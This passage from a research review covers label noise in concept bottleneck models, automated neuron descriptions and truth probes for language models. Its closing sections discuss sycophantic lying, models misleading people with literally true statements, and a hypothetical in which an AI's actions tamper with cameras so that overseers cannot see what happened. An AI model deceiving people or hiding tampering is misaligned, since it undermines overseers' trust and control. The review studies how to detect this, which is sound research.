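Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, changed the training objective instead. The usual one, binary cross-entropy, treats every recorded label as correct. Theirs, called CPO, assumes only that the recorded label is better than a guess drawn from the network's own predictions. If the guess matches the label, nothing changes. If it differs, the network moves towards the label. Let q be the probability that the network gives to the recorded label. The average size of an update is then proportional to

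1 − q for the usual objective, and (1 − q)² for CPO.

CPO's updates are never larger than those of the usual objective, and Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels therefore push CPO's average update less far from what correct labels alone would give. This proof does not explain much, since dividing the usual objective by ten would have the same effect. The reduction is also smallest where it would be most useful. When the network gives a wrong label a probability of only 0.1, CPO reduces the update from 0.9 to 0.81.

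The formula suggests that CPO makes a network less confident. Suppose a bird has white underparts, and 10% of the labels for such birds are flipped. Under the usual objective, the opposing effects of the correct and flipped labels balance when the network gives "white underparts" a probability of 0.9. Under CPO, they balance at 0.75. The researchers found that CPO models were generally less confident. When they covered up one bird, the CPO model gave its white underparts a probability of 0.53, while the ordinary model gave them a probability near zero.

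The experiments are better evidence for the method than the proof is. Penaloza and colleagues flipped each training label with a probability of 10% to 40% in CUB, AwA2 and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. CPO generally preserved class accuracy, the ROC AUC of the concepts and the benefit of corrections better than the usual objective, though corrections helped much less at 40%. They also tested two more realistic kinds of error on CUB. In one, the flip rate rose from 10% for the labels the original annotator was most sure of to 40% for the least certain ones. In the other, they altered labels within groups of related attributes, as when someone mistakes red wings for brown.

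| Training labels (CUB) | Usual: species right (%) | Usual: concept AUC | CPO: species right (%) | CPO: concept AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.3 | 0.937 | 80.0 | 0.952 |
| Flipped by annotator certainty | 73.3 | 0.876 | 79.3 | 0.913 |
| Altered within groups, 10% | 74.1 | 0.914 | 79.6 | 0.941 |
| Altered within groups, 40% | 68.2 | 0.652 | 78.0 | 0.695 |

In the last row, CPO kept almost all of its species accuracy, but its attributes lost much of their meaning. None of the models in this table collapsed as Park and colleagues' independent models did, probably because the models here were trained jointly.

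### Errors already in the bird labels

Both studies treat the unaltered CUB labels as their noise-free baseline, but those labels have problems too. Crowd workers recorded whether each of 312 attributes was present in each photograph and how certain they were, and *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks* (2023) notes that the results are inconsistent. Koh and colleagues dealt with this by taking a majority vote within each class of bird. If workers saw black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow got the label "black wings".

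The species-wide vote removes many random mistakes but creates a new kind of error, because a crow whose wings are out of sight still gets its species' wing label. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) compared the species-wide labels with the workers' labels for individual photographs and found that the two agreed only about 82–84% of the time. Leaving out labels the workers were unsure of barely raised agreement, so uncertain guesses cannot be the main cause. The comparison does not show which label is wrong when the two disagree.

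A disagreement of 16–18% affects a model differently from flipping that share of the labels, because an error that applies to every photograph of a species still helps the model recognise the species. Park and colleagues provide an example, although they interpret it as a case of harmful noise. They had ChatGPT assign attributes to each species, and its answers agreed with the human labels only 21.8% of the time. A model trained on ChatGPT's answers still identified 68.5% of the birds, compared with 74.3% for one trained on the human labels. Good species accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the attributes are right.

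Species-wide labels also exaggerate how much corrections help. Setting all 112 attributes to the values for a crow nearly identifies the bird as a crow, which is why accuracy reaches 99.8%. A birdwatcher who could correct only what is visible in the photograph would probably improve accuracy less. Koh and colleagues' other data set, of knee x-rays, avoids this problem because radiologists labelled each image separately.

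Real labeling errors are also less uniform than random flips. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) checked 12 attributes that people can label with at least 95% consistency. Even for these, error rates in the published labels varied greatly between attributes, and between "yes" and "no" labels for the same attribute.

### Leakage

A predicted concept can also mislead when every label is correct. Suppose crows and ravens both have black wings, and g gives "black wings" a score of 0.91 for crows and 0.97 for ravens. Both scores mean "yes", so the predicted attribute is always right, but f can use the difference between the scores to separate the species. This is called leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that recognises men partly by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept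 "young".

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the class using mutual information, I:

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

The predicted concept Ĉᵢ gives more information about the class Y than the true concept Cᵢ does. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a simpler measure, the amount by which the model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible with the true concepts. That measure is almost useless for CUB, where the species-wide labels already identify nearly every bird. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* uses a more suitable test, training classifiers on only the concepts least related to the class, once with true values and once with predicted values. If the predicted values give higher accuracy, they contain extra information about the class.

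Joint training makes leakage easier, because the class error also shapes ĉ. With 40% of the labels flipped, Park and colleagues' joint model got only 57.3% of the CUB attributes right but still identified 50.1% of the species. On AwA2 the figures were 57.4% and 81.7%. This looks like leakage, but it could have other causes. After so many flips, a bird with black wings might score 0.48 for that attribute and a bird without them 0.42. With a threshold of 0.5, the model would get the first bird wrong, but its scores would still distinguish the two. ROC AUC ignores such shifts, and it also fell, to 0.695, in the CPO model with 40% of groups altered. Even so, 112 weakly informative attribute scores could together identify a species.

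Correcting a concept score replaces it with the true value, which removes any other information the score contained. If accuracy then fell, that would suggest f had relied on the extra information. Penaloza and colleagues do not report this test for the altered groups.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a partial remedy, which is to round each concept to yes or no before f receives it. This removes the decimals, but g could still learn wrong answers that happen to help f. Rounding may also reduce accuracy when the concepts leave out something the task requires. For example, the CelebA task has 256 classes built from eight yes-or-no attributes, but the model receives labels for only six of them. Knowing all six still leaves four possible classes.

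Leakage is a good reason to doubt the claim in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) that models trained on concept labels always match human concepts. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) gives another reason. It finds that models with high concept accuracy may still base a concept on fragmented or mixed evidence, much as the horse probes relied on fields.

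### What carries over to probes

The collapse to 4.0% does not carry over to probing, because a probe's labels never change the network under study. Corrections do not carry over directly either, because an ordinary network may not use the direction that a probe finds, whereas a bottleneck model always uses its concept scores.

Researchers could still use the method of adding noise to test the formula for mislabelled comments. They could take labels from a rule, such as the one for walls in Go, flip them at known rates, and train a new probe at each rate. If the scores fell as the formula predicts, they would have more reason to use it on real comments. Because of leakage, a variable can carry extra information even after being trained to match a concept, so there is even less reason to trust the name of a direction that nobody trained to match one.

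Koh and colleagues trained linear probes on an ordinary bird network. The probes got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, against 3.4% for the independent bottleneck model, and the researchers concluded that such a network is hard to interpret through these concepts afterwards. Even the 90.7% that the probes got right is doubtful evidence that the network represents the attributes. Every bird of a species has the same labels, so a probe could predict wing colour from the species without any information about wings. Researchers could test for this with a version of Hewitt and Liang's control task, by giving each species a random set of attributes and measuring how well new probes predict them.

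## Descriptions of single neurons and features, by people and by language models

In the cases so far, people labelled inputs, such as boards or photographs, and researchers looked inside a network for something that matched. Researchers can also start from the network by choosing a single neuron, collecting the inputs that activate it most and asking someone what those inputs have in common. That person can mention things that nobody thought to put on a list of labels. But there is usually no other record of what the neuron does, so a poor description is hard to catch.

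### One sentence per neuron

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, collected descriptions of about 20,000 neurons in seven image networks. Four of the networks classify photographs, two generate them, and one learned from unlabeled photographs. Most of the neurons are channels, which respond to the same pattern at every position in an image.

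For each neuron, the researchers took the 15 images that activated it most and highlighted the regions where its activation was in the top 1%. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote one sentence summarising everything inside the highlighted regions. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the regions might show several different things. Three workers described each neuron, which gave about 60,000 descriptions. Before starting, workers had to pass a short test in which they picked the best description for each of two neurons. They spent about 30 seconds on each description and earned eight cents for it.

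The workers described 15 images rather than the neuron itself, so they could not know whether the neuron also responds more weakly to something else. Hernandez and colleagues call the descriptions partial and potentially noisy.

They used BERTScore to measure agreement between workers. BERTScore matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, using a language model to judge similarity. Identical texts score 1.

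| Network | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on Places365 (scenes) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (classifier) | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| ResNet152 (classifier) | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| BigGAN (generator) | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| DINO (no labels) | 0.23 | – |

The workers disagree about how general a description should be, so these low scores don't mean that they were careless. Three workers described one neuron as "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes", and they could all be right about the same 15 images. For another neuron, the descriptions were "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". The formula for mislabelled Go comments does not cover this kind of disagreement, because no label is wrong.

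The difference still matters to a researcher. The first neuron should respond to a rope if it detects long, thin objects, but not if it detects brown snakes. Showing the network a rope might settle this, but asking more workers to look at the same 15 images would not.

### From descriptions to an automatic describer

Hernandez and colleagues used the descriptions to train MILAN, a system that writes descriptions of new neurons. It combines two models. One estimates P(d | E), the probability that a person who saw the highlighted regions E would write the description d. The other estimates P(d), the probability that a person would write d about any neuron at all. MILAN takes 50 descriptions that are likely given the images and chooses the one with the highest

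score(d) = log P(d | E) − 0.2 × log P(d).

The second term favours descriptions that are rare across neurons. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.02 given a neuron's images and 0.02 for any neuron, while "animal legs" has a probability of 0.01 given the images and 0.0001 for any neuron. With natural logarithms, "animals" scores −3.13 and "animal legs" scores −2.76, so MILAN chooses the more specific description even though a person would be less likely to write it.

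The researchers tested MILAN on four networks left out of its training. Its agreement with the workers' descriptions was 0.31 to 0.38, compared with 0.27 to 0.34 without the second term. An older method, which names neurons after labelled objects and textures like those in Broden, scored 0.21 to 0.25.

MILAN's descriptions therefore agreed with people's descriptions more than people's agreed with one another's. The gap was even larger when MILAN had trained on other neurons from the same network. For the image generator trained on scenes, MILAN scored 0.52, while two workers scored 0.24. Part of the gap may come from how the scoring combines three reference descriptions, but MILAN's short descriptions and small vocabulary also make agreement with most people likely. Its descriptions averaged 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for the workers, and used about 1,000 different words, compared with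 4,600. For unfamiliar concepts, it sometimes produced a vague phrase, such as "similar color patterns" for a neuron that a worker had described as "sea life". At other times its description was specific but wrong, such as "noodle dishes" for brass instruments.

Other researchers have since used the workers' descriptions as a benchmark. For example, Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues (2023), in *DeVil*, trained a different describer on them and reported closer agreement with people than MILAN achieved. Whether it is a better describer depends on how well agreement with people measures the quality of a description.

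### Why "depiction" can be the best description

Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, found that it may be worth very little. Their system, Describe-and-Dissect, describes neurons without training a new model. An existing program captions the images that most activate a neuron, and a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, summarises what the captions share in five candidate descriptions. An image generator then draws ten pictures of each candidate. The system chooses a description mainly by how strongly its pictures activate the neuron, but also considers how much they resemble the original images.

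To compare describers, they chose 103 ResNet152 neurons for which at least two of the three workers had written similar descriptions. They scored each describer by how similar its descriptions were to the workers', using BERTScore, CLIP and MPNet. They also scored the word "depiction" as the description of every neuron.

| Description | CLIP | MPNet | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.770 | 0.139 | 0.847 |
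| CLIP-Dissect (picks from a word list) | 0.739 | 0.197 | 0.837 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.777 | 0.109 | 0.849 |
| "depiction" for every neuron | 0.786 | 0.250 | 0.854 |
| One worker against another | 0.788 | 0.122 | 0.848 |

"Depiction" beat every describer overall on all three measures. In the last group of layers, Describe-and-Dissect was ahead of it on two of them, by very little on CLIP. The measures also disagree about the real describers, since MPNet ranks them in the opposite order from the other two. (The BERTScores here are on a different scale from those that Hernandez and colleagues reported.)

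Bai and colleagues blame noise and disagreement among the workers. A short calculation shows how disagreement rewards vagueness. CLIP and MPNet turn each text into an arrow of length 1, and the researchers compared the arrows by cosine similarity. Suppose that three descriptions of a neuron have an average similarity of c to one another. Copying one of them word for word would give an average similarity to all three of

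(1 + 2c)/3,

because the copy matches one description perfectly and the others only as well as the workers matched each other. A description whose arrow pointed in the average direction of all three would do better, with

√((1 + 2c)/3).

At the MPNet figure of c = 0.12, the copy scores 0.41 and the compromise scores 0.64. There may be no real phrase exactly in the middle, but a phrase slightly similar to all three can score higher than one that matches "brown snakes" and misses the other two.

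"Depiction" scored well even though it was the same word for every neuron. If each score is an average over a neuron's three descriptions, the same reasoning applies to all 309 descriptions together. For a constant word to score 0.25, descriptions of different neurons must have an average similarity of at least 0.06. So around half of the 0.12 similarity between workers describing the same neuron, and perhaps more, would also appear if they had described different neurons, since most of them were writing short phrases about things in photographs.

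Bai and colleagues conclude that the data set is too unreliable for comparing describers. That is fair for the way they and others had used it, but the scoring is partly at fault. Researchers could score each description against the workers' texts for its own neuron, then subtract its score against the texts for other neurons. The description "depiction" would then score exactly zero on average. This subtraction would serve the same purpose for descriptions as a control task does for probes. The workers' texts might contain more usable information than the raw scores suggest.

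It may also be better to have people judge descriptions than write them. In another experiment, Bai and colleagues showed workers the ten images that most activated a neuron and asked them to rate four descriptions from 1 to 5. For a ResNet50, Describe-and-Dissect averaged 4.15, CLIP-Dissect 3.67 and MILAN 3.21. But ratings have faults too. The researchers discarded about a quarter of the responses because workers had chosen as best a description they had not rated highest. They also note that how they chose the ten images probably put MILAN at a disadvantage. And they asked whether each description was accurate for most of the images, so even one as vague as "depiction", which was not among the options, could arguably have earned a high rating.

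Another test from the same study does penalize vague descriptions. The researchers took the name of a category that the network had never been trained on, found the neuron with the most similar description, and measured how well its activation picked out images of that category. If every neuron had the same description, the descriptions wouldn't help in choosing one. On one set of 100 categories, the neurons chosen using Describe-and-Dissect's descriptions had an average ROC AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.65 for those chosen using MILAN's. This test needs only category labels, which people agree on far more easily than on a sentence about 15 images.

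### Features that part labels miss

A list of labels written in advance avoids disagreements over wording, but it can leave out what a network has learned. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) give several examples in *FaCT*. They built image classifiers that base their output entirely on features found by a sparse autoencoder, and they can trace each feature exactly to the pixels that activate it. An earlier test of whether such a feature is consistent measured how well its pixels overlap with an object part that people had outlined.

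Some of their features responded consistently to the same thing across images but would still have failed that test. One picked out the masts of ships, which the annotators had not outlined. Others picked out grass, helmets or floral dresses, which are not parts of the annotated animals and vehicles. In other cases, the outlines were the wrong size. A feature for the blaze on a dog's face, the pale stripe between its eyes, covered only a fraction of any outlined part, and another responded to the windows of a minivan, which had no separate outline.

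These failures come from the annotation scheme, not from a gap in human vocabulary. People have words for masts and blazes, and anyone asked to outline a mast could do it. The examples show that a low overlap score is weak evidence against a feature, but not that networks use concepts people cannot name.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues replaced the outlines with a second network, DINOv2, which learned from images without labels and gives similar activations to similar parts of different images. Their C²-score works as follows:

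1. For each image that activates a feature, average DINOv2's activations over the pixels, giving more weight to pixels that contribute more to the feature.
2. Compare these averages between every pair of images by cosine similarity, giving more weight to images that activate the feature strongly.
3. Subtract the score of a "random" feature, whose pixels are chosen by chance.

The subtraction in the third step matters a great deal, because a random feature scored 0.0005 when the images came from all of ImageNet's categories but 0.40 when they all came from one category. Without it, a method that looks for features within a single category would score 0.40 even if its features were random, much as "depiction" did well without describing any neuron. On the final block of a ResNet50, the sparse autoencoder's features averaged 0.37 and the network's own channels averaged 0.09.

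The researchers compared the C²-score with ratings from 38 volunteers, who had judged how interpretable the features were on a five-point scale. For features in late layers, the score's ranking correlated positively with every volunteer's ratings, above 0.4 for 33 of them and above 0.7 for 20. This is encouraging, but the researchers point out that they designed the study to compare kinds of feature, not to test the score. Volunteers rated whether they could find a meaning in a feature, which is not quite the same as consistency. If their ratings included the network's own channels, which did worse on both measures, that difference alone would produce some correlation.

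The C²-score still depends on a reference, which is now DINOv2. It rates a feature as consistent if the feature's regions are similar according to DINOv2, so a distinction that DINOv2 does not capture would get a low score, however reliably the classifier makes it. The score also doesn't show what a feature represents, so the researchers named features with CLIP-Dissect, which matches them to common English words. The names "balls" and "jerseys" fit well for two features that contributed to a confusion between basketball and volleyball. But for a feature that the researchers themselves describe as limbs, the best name they could choose from three suggestions was "flexible".

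### Language models as annotators

Paying people to describe every neuron in a large language model would be expensive. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, treat this as the method that most later ones build on. GPT-4 reads passages of text that strongly activate a neuron and writes a description. A language model then tests the description by using only it and a passage to predict how strongly the neuron responds to each word or word fragment, on a scale from 0 to 10. The description's score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations.

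By this measure, most of the descriptions were poor. Only about 1,000 neurons, or one in 300, had a score of at least 0.8. The low scores may be due to the neurons rather than GPT-4, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which one short description can't cover. This is a large part of why researchers now prefer to describe the features of sparse autoencoders, which are meant to respond to one thing each.

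The score also depends on which passages are used. Suppose a neuron responds only to the word "Paris" and the description reads "capital cities". In a passage of ten words where Paris is the only capital, the guesses would be perfect and the correlation would be 1. If the ten words included three other capitals, the correlation would fall to 0.41. Testing a description only on passages that activate the neuron strongly can therefore hide that the description is too broad. Bills and colleagues found that language models often write overly broad descriptions.

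Feldhus and Kopf divide the tests now in use into five groups.

| Test | Question | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Can a language model predict the activations from the description? | A good score may be owed to the simulator |
| Inputs | Does the feature respond more to texts that fit the description? | Says nothing about the output |
| Outputs | Does strengthening the feature change the output as described? | May miss when the feature is active |
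| Text similarity | Does the description resemble a reference text? | Can reward vague wording |
| Human judgement | Do people find it accurate and clear? | People judge only the examples they see |

Tests of inputs often use ROC AUC, as probing does, with the feature's activation in place of the probe's score. They can also share a weakness with probes. The survey includes *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers* (Heap and colleagues, 2025). If features of an untrained network can also get convincing descriptions, a good score may partly reflect patterns in the text that any network would pass on. Descriptions therefore need the same control that Tomlin and colleagues used when they compared their trained Go network with one that had random weights.

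Feldhus and Kopf consider output tests the most rigorous. For example, a researcher strengthens a feature described as "legal clauses" and checks whether legal wording becomes more likely. A description can pass every input test and still fail an output test. In some studies, people also judge whether the change in output fits the description. But most automatic tests still measure only correlation.

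Hernandez and colleagues provided an early example of testing neuron descriptions through a network's output, using MILAN on an image classifier. They trained the classifier on photographs, half of which had the correct category written in a corner. On photographs with a random category written there, its accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on photographs without misleading text. MILAN described 300 of the 1,024 neurons they examined as responding to text, words or letters. Removing 13 of these raised accuracy on the misleading photographs by 4.9 points. Choosing from all the neurons by the same procedure, without the descriptions, raised it by less than one point. So the descriptions did pick out neurons that made the network use the written labels. For the 4.9-point gain, the researchers had used the misleading photographs to decide how many neurons to remove. When they didn't, the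 gain was 3.1 points.

### Does a machine annotator remove the noise?

Machine descriptions are more repeatable than human ones. When Bai and colleagues replaced the captioning program in Describe-and-Dissect with a newer one, the old and new descriptions had an average CLIP similarity of 0.87. Descriptions of the same neuron by two human workers had a similarity of 0.79, which is no better than "depiction". The comparison is rough, because it involves different networks and the two machine versions shared the rest of the system. Repeatability is also not enough, because two versions of one system can choose the same description every time even when the images fit another equally well. When one person describes a neuron as responding to snakes and another says long, thin objects, their disagreement exposes that ambiguity.

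Some of that consistency comes from human wording in the instructions. Bai and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo two examples of good summaries written by people, including "red-themed scenes". The descriptions it produced include "blue-themed oceanic scenes", "green-themed imagery", "dark-themed imagery" and "yellow-themed flora and patterns". These may well be accurate, since many neurons in early layers do respond to colour, but one person's phrase seems to have set the wording of many descriptions. One person's habits would have had much less influence on 60,000 separate human descriptions.

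One network sorts satellite images into ten kinds of land. "Fishing" was the most common concept in the descriptions of its last group of layers and accounted for 42% of the neurons there. When the researchers removed all of these neurons, accuracy in each of the ten classes stayed the same to two decimal places. They conclude that the fishing neurons are irrelevant to the task. A simpler possibility is that the neurons never respond to anything. The researchers chose the images for each description from satellite photographs and two collections of ordinary photographs, including ImageNet. If a neuron's activation is always zero, a program that looks for its "most activating" images may just return the first ones on the list, and ImageNet's first category is the tench, a fish often photographed in the hands of anglers. The study doesn't test this explanation. If it is right, the describer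 summarised the photographs correctly, but the description is still uninformative about the neurons. A human worker would have made the same mistake, but might have become suspicious after seeing the same photographs many times.

Removing a different group of neurons, described as pink or purple, lowered average accuracy from 95.3% to 24.3%. These neurons clearly matter, but the drop is not evidence that they respond to colour. They made up 30% of that part of the network, and the researchers did not test the effect of removing the same number of randomly chosen active neurons.

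It isn't yet clear which concepts language models tend to overlook. Feldhus and Kopf suggest that the models may favour simple concepts, such as names of cities, over abstract relations, such as the agreement between a verb and its subject. Language models also learned their words from people, so they are no better placed than people to describe a distinction for which no words exist. Some researchers would rather invent new words for such distinctions. Language models may also be worse than people at showing when a neuron has no clear meaning. A worker with nothing to say can leave an awkward or rambling description, which looks doubtful, whereas Describe-and-Dissect tends to give such neurons a tidy label such as "patterned items".

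### Checking machine-written names with people

Researchers now use machine-written labels to train models as well as to describe finished ones. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built a library of concepts called Atlas. Their system produced hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merged them into just over 33,000 concepts. They then trained an annotator to assign these concepts to passages of text and applied it to more than a trillion words and word fragments. Their language model, Steerling-8B, is a kind of concept bottleneck model. It has a layer of these concepts between its main network and its output, with extra room for information that the named concepts do not cover.

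No group of people could label that much text, so the only alternative to machine labels is no labels. As in other concept bottleneck models, the model can learn the annotator's mistakes, and a test that uses the same annotator as its reference will not detect them.

People can still check a sample, and Madsen and colleagues ran a human study of how interpretable the library is. One way to check a concept's name is to show people a list of words associated with it, without the name, and have them either suggest a name or choose from several. Choosing is easier to score, but the result depends on the wrong options. A person who sees "judge", "plaintiff" and "verdict" will easily choose "court proceedings" over "baking", "volcanoes" and "tennis", but may do little better than chance if the other options are "legal disputes", "criminal trials" and "civil lawsuits". Asking people to suggest the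 name avoids this problem, but someone then has to decide whether "lawsuits" is close enough to "court proceedings", which brings back the difficulty of comparing short texts.

The source of the words determines what such a test can show. If they come from passages that the annotator labelled with the concept, success means that the name suits the passages, and the language model plays no part in the result. If they are words that the model becomes more likely to write when researchers strengthen the concept, people are judging the concept's effect on the output, so someone who recognises "court proceedings" from them has learned something about the model.

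## Language models: human true-or-false labels and what the probe finds

True-or-false labels on simple statements, such as "Tripoli is in Libya", are among the most reliable human annotations, whereas people may describe the same neuron in different ways. Researchers have used these labels to search language models for a "truth direction", a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones. They hope that a probe could then show when a model's answer contradicts its own estimate of what is true.

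These probes work like the ones for atari or horses. They usually read the activations at the end of the sentence, where the model has information about all the earlier words.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested whether such probes find truth or something that usually accompanies it. They reconstructed an experiment by Azaria and Mitchell, who had assembled 6,084 true and false statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions, including the false statement "Alan Turing invented the power loom". Azaria and Mitchell took some statements from reliable tables and others from ChatGPT, whose output they checked by hand, so people did not label every sentence individually. Levinstein and Herrmann also used 10,000 statements about capital cities from the same source.

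The model was LLaMA 30b, which has 60 layers. The probes were small neural networks with three hidden layers. Levinstein and Herrmann trained them on every topic but one and tested them on that one. They also tested the probes on negated versions of some of that topic's statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", for example. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would be about 50% accurate.

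| Layer | Facts (%) | Negated facts (%) | Negated facts, after training on other negations (%) | Companies (%) | Negated companies (%) | Negated companies, after training on other negations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 | 72.2 | 55.5 | 56.7 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 | 74.2 | 43.1 | 59.6 |

The probes did well on the plain statements, but in five cases out of six they did worse than guessing on the negated ones. A probe that ignored "not" would give a negated fact the same score as the original, so it would be right only 17% to 19% of the time. The real probes were right 37% to 41% of the time, so the word made some difference, but not enough to match guessing. Label noise can't explain this, because negating a statement reverses its label.

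In a second round, Levinstein and Herrmann also trained the probes for negated facts on the plain facts and on 550 negated statements about companies. The probes' accuracy rose to between 53% and 60%. They conclude that the original probes had probably learned something that correlates with truth in simple sentences. The photograph studies found a similar problem when a horse probe worked without being trained on any pictures of horses.

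### Were the training statements too narrow?

Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more varied training statements would probably produce better probes. Their second round was a weak test of this, because the 550 negated statements made up only about 3% of the training data. A probe could misclassify all of them and still fit the rest.

A simple model shows how narrow training causes the reversal. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for one with "not". Suppose that a probe's score has two parts:

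score = g × t + s × t × p

The first part follows the truth of the statement. The second follows its truth with "not" removed, so "Paris is not in France" gets the same value as "Paris is in France". On plain statements, the score is (g + s) × t, so training on these alone cannot distinguish the two parts. On negated statements, the score is (g − s) × t, and if s is larger than g, the probe ranks every false negated statement above every true one. If the training data contains plenty of both kinds, only the first part predicts the label on both.

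In 2024, Bürger and colleagues found two directions of this kind at layer 12 of a language model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured them at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on plain statements about cities were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward, but from layer 4 to layer 10 their ROC AUC on negated statements was about 0. At layer 7, the second direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the first about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%. In deeper layers, the first direction dominated, and probes trained on plain statements also worked on negated ones.

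Levinstein and Herrmann's probes may have failed because of the model they used, LLaMA 30b. Depth does not explain the failure, because they had probed the model's last layers. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on plain statements and tested them on negated ones, using eight models and six topics. The probes failed on all six topics for both versions of Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four for the 13-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models and on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues argue that weaker models don't represent truth consistently, so no probe could find a consistent direction in them. The probes' failure on LLaMA 30b fits this pattern, because that model is older than all eight.

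However, they counted any ROC AUC above 0.5 as a success. In another of their experiments, one kind of probe scored 0.58 on a network with random weights, which would have counted as a success. The number of successes therefore shows that larger and newer models do better, but not that their probes are good.

### Truth probes on new kinds of statement

In 2026, researchers tried truth probes on a much wider range of statements. The table gives some of the results.

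| Model | Probe trained on | Tested on | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | one-step arithmetic | facts about cities (plain, negated and combined) | 0.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | counting over two cities | counting over five cities | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | any one of five kinds of truth | two kinds of lying | about 0.55 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | lying on request | five kinds of truth | about 0.28 |

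The first two rows come from Poulis and colleagues. An example of a counting statement is that exactly two cities on a list are in Germany. With only two cities, a model can compare two facts without counting, which may be why the probe did not transfer to longer lists. A probe trained directly on lists of five reached 0.82, so the activations did contain some information about those answers. For arithmetic with three operations, even a probe trained on the same task scored only 0.59 with one of the prompts. The model may never have worked out the result, which would leave no estimate for a probe to find. Poulis and colleagues did not check how well the model itself answered.

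The other rows come from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested statements that are true by definition, as a matter of fact, by logic, within a work of fiction or as a matter of ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four, much better than the probes of 2023 did. The new probes did not work on two kinds of lying.

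For the first kind, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as a sycophantic lie. They judged the second answer against the model's first answer, not a human label, which is sensible for testing whether the model departs from its own estimate. But the model may sometimes have changed its estimate because an apparent expert disagreed, in which case the second answer would not be a lie.

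For the second kind, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Since the user now expected falsehoods, Ying and colleagues counted true statements as the lies. By these labels, a probe that followed truth would score near 0, and one that followed the user's expectations would score near 1. The probes scored close to 0.5, so they followed neither consistently. A probe trained on all the data did well on everything, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence of a general truth direction. But this probe has to rate true statements high in ordinary contexts and low after the request to lie, so it follows something closer to honesty than to truth.

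The researchers also compared the directions of their probes. Ordinary cosine similarity predicted poorly how well a probe would transfer from one data set to another (R² = 0.56). A version that gives more weight to directions in which the test activations vary a lot predicted it almost perfectly (R² = 0.98):

similarity = (w₁ᵀ Σ w₂) / √((w₁ᵀ Σ w₁) × (w₂ᵀ Σ w₂))

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This is the same as the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Since one of the two was trained for that data and is nearly always right, a probe whose scores correlate with it must do well too. The result is therefore not much of an explanation, but it is another reason not to read much into the low cosine similarities in the photograph studies.

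True-or-false labels don't capture some kinds of deception. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some models can reliably mislead without stating anything false. A misleading but accurate sentence is correctly labelled "true", so even a probe that detects falsehood perfectly would not flag it.

### What annotators believe and what the model estimates

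A label records what the annotator, or whoever compiled the table, believes to be true. The difference between belief and truth hardly matters for a fact like the location of Tripoli. But Levinstein and Herrmann point out that many properties coincide with truth on any set of statements that people can label with confidence. A probe might have detected "true and easy to check online", "true and commonly believed" or "accepted by scientists" instead of truth and scored just as well.

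Mistakes in the labels can even make a probe for the wrong property score higher. Suppose annotators mislabel ten of 1,000 statements. A probe that follows human opinion will match all their labels, while one that follows the truth will match only 99%. Azaria and Mitchell's collection has at least one doubtful case, a statement that humans have five senses.

This problem is central to *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center. The report describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show after various actions, so that people can choose the actions with the best results. Some actions would tamper with the cameras, and the predicted pictures would look fine whatever had really happened. The model's activations might contain the fact that someone had tampered with the cameras, but people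 looking at the pictures would not know.

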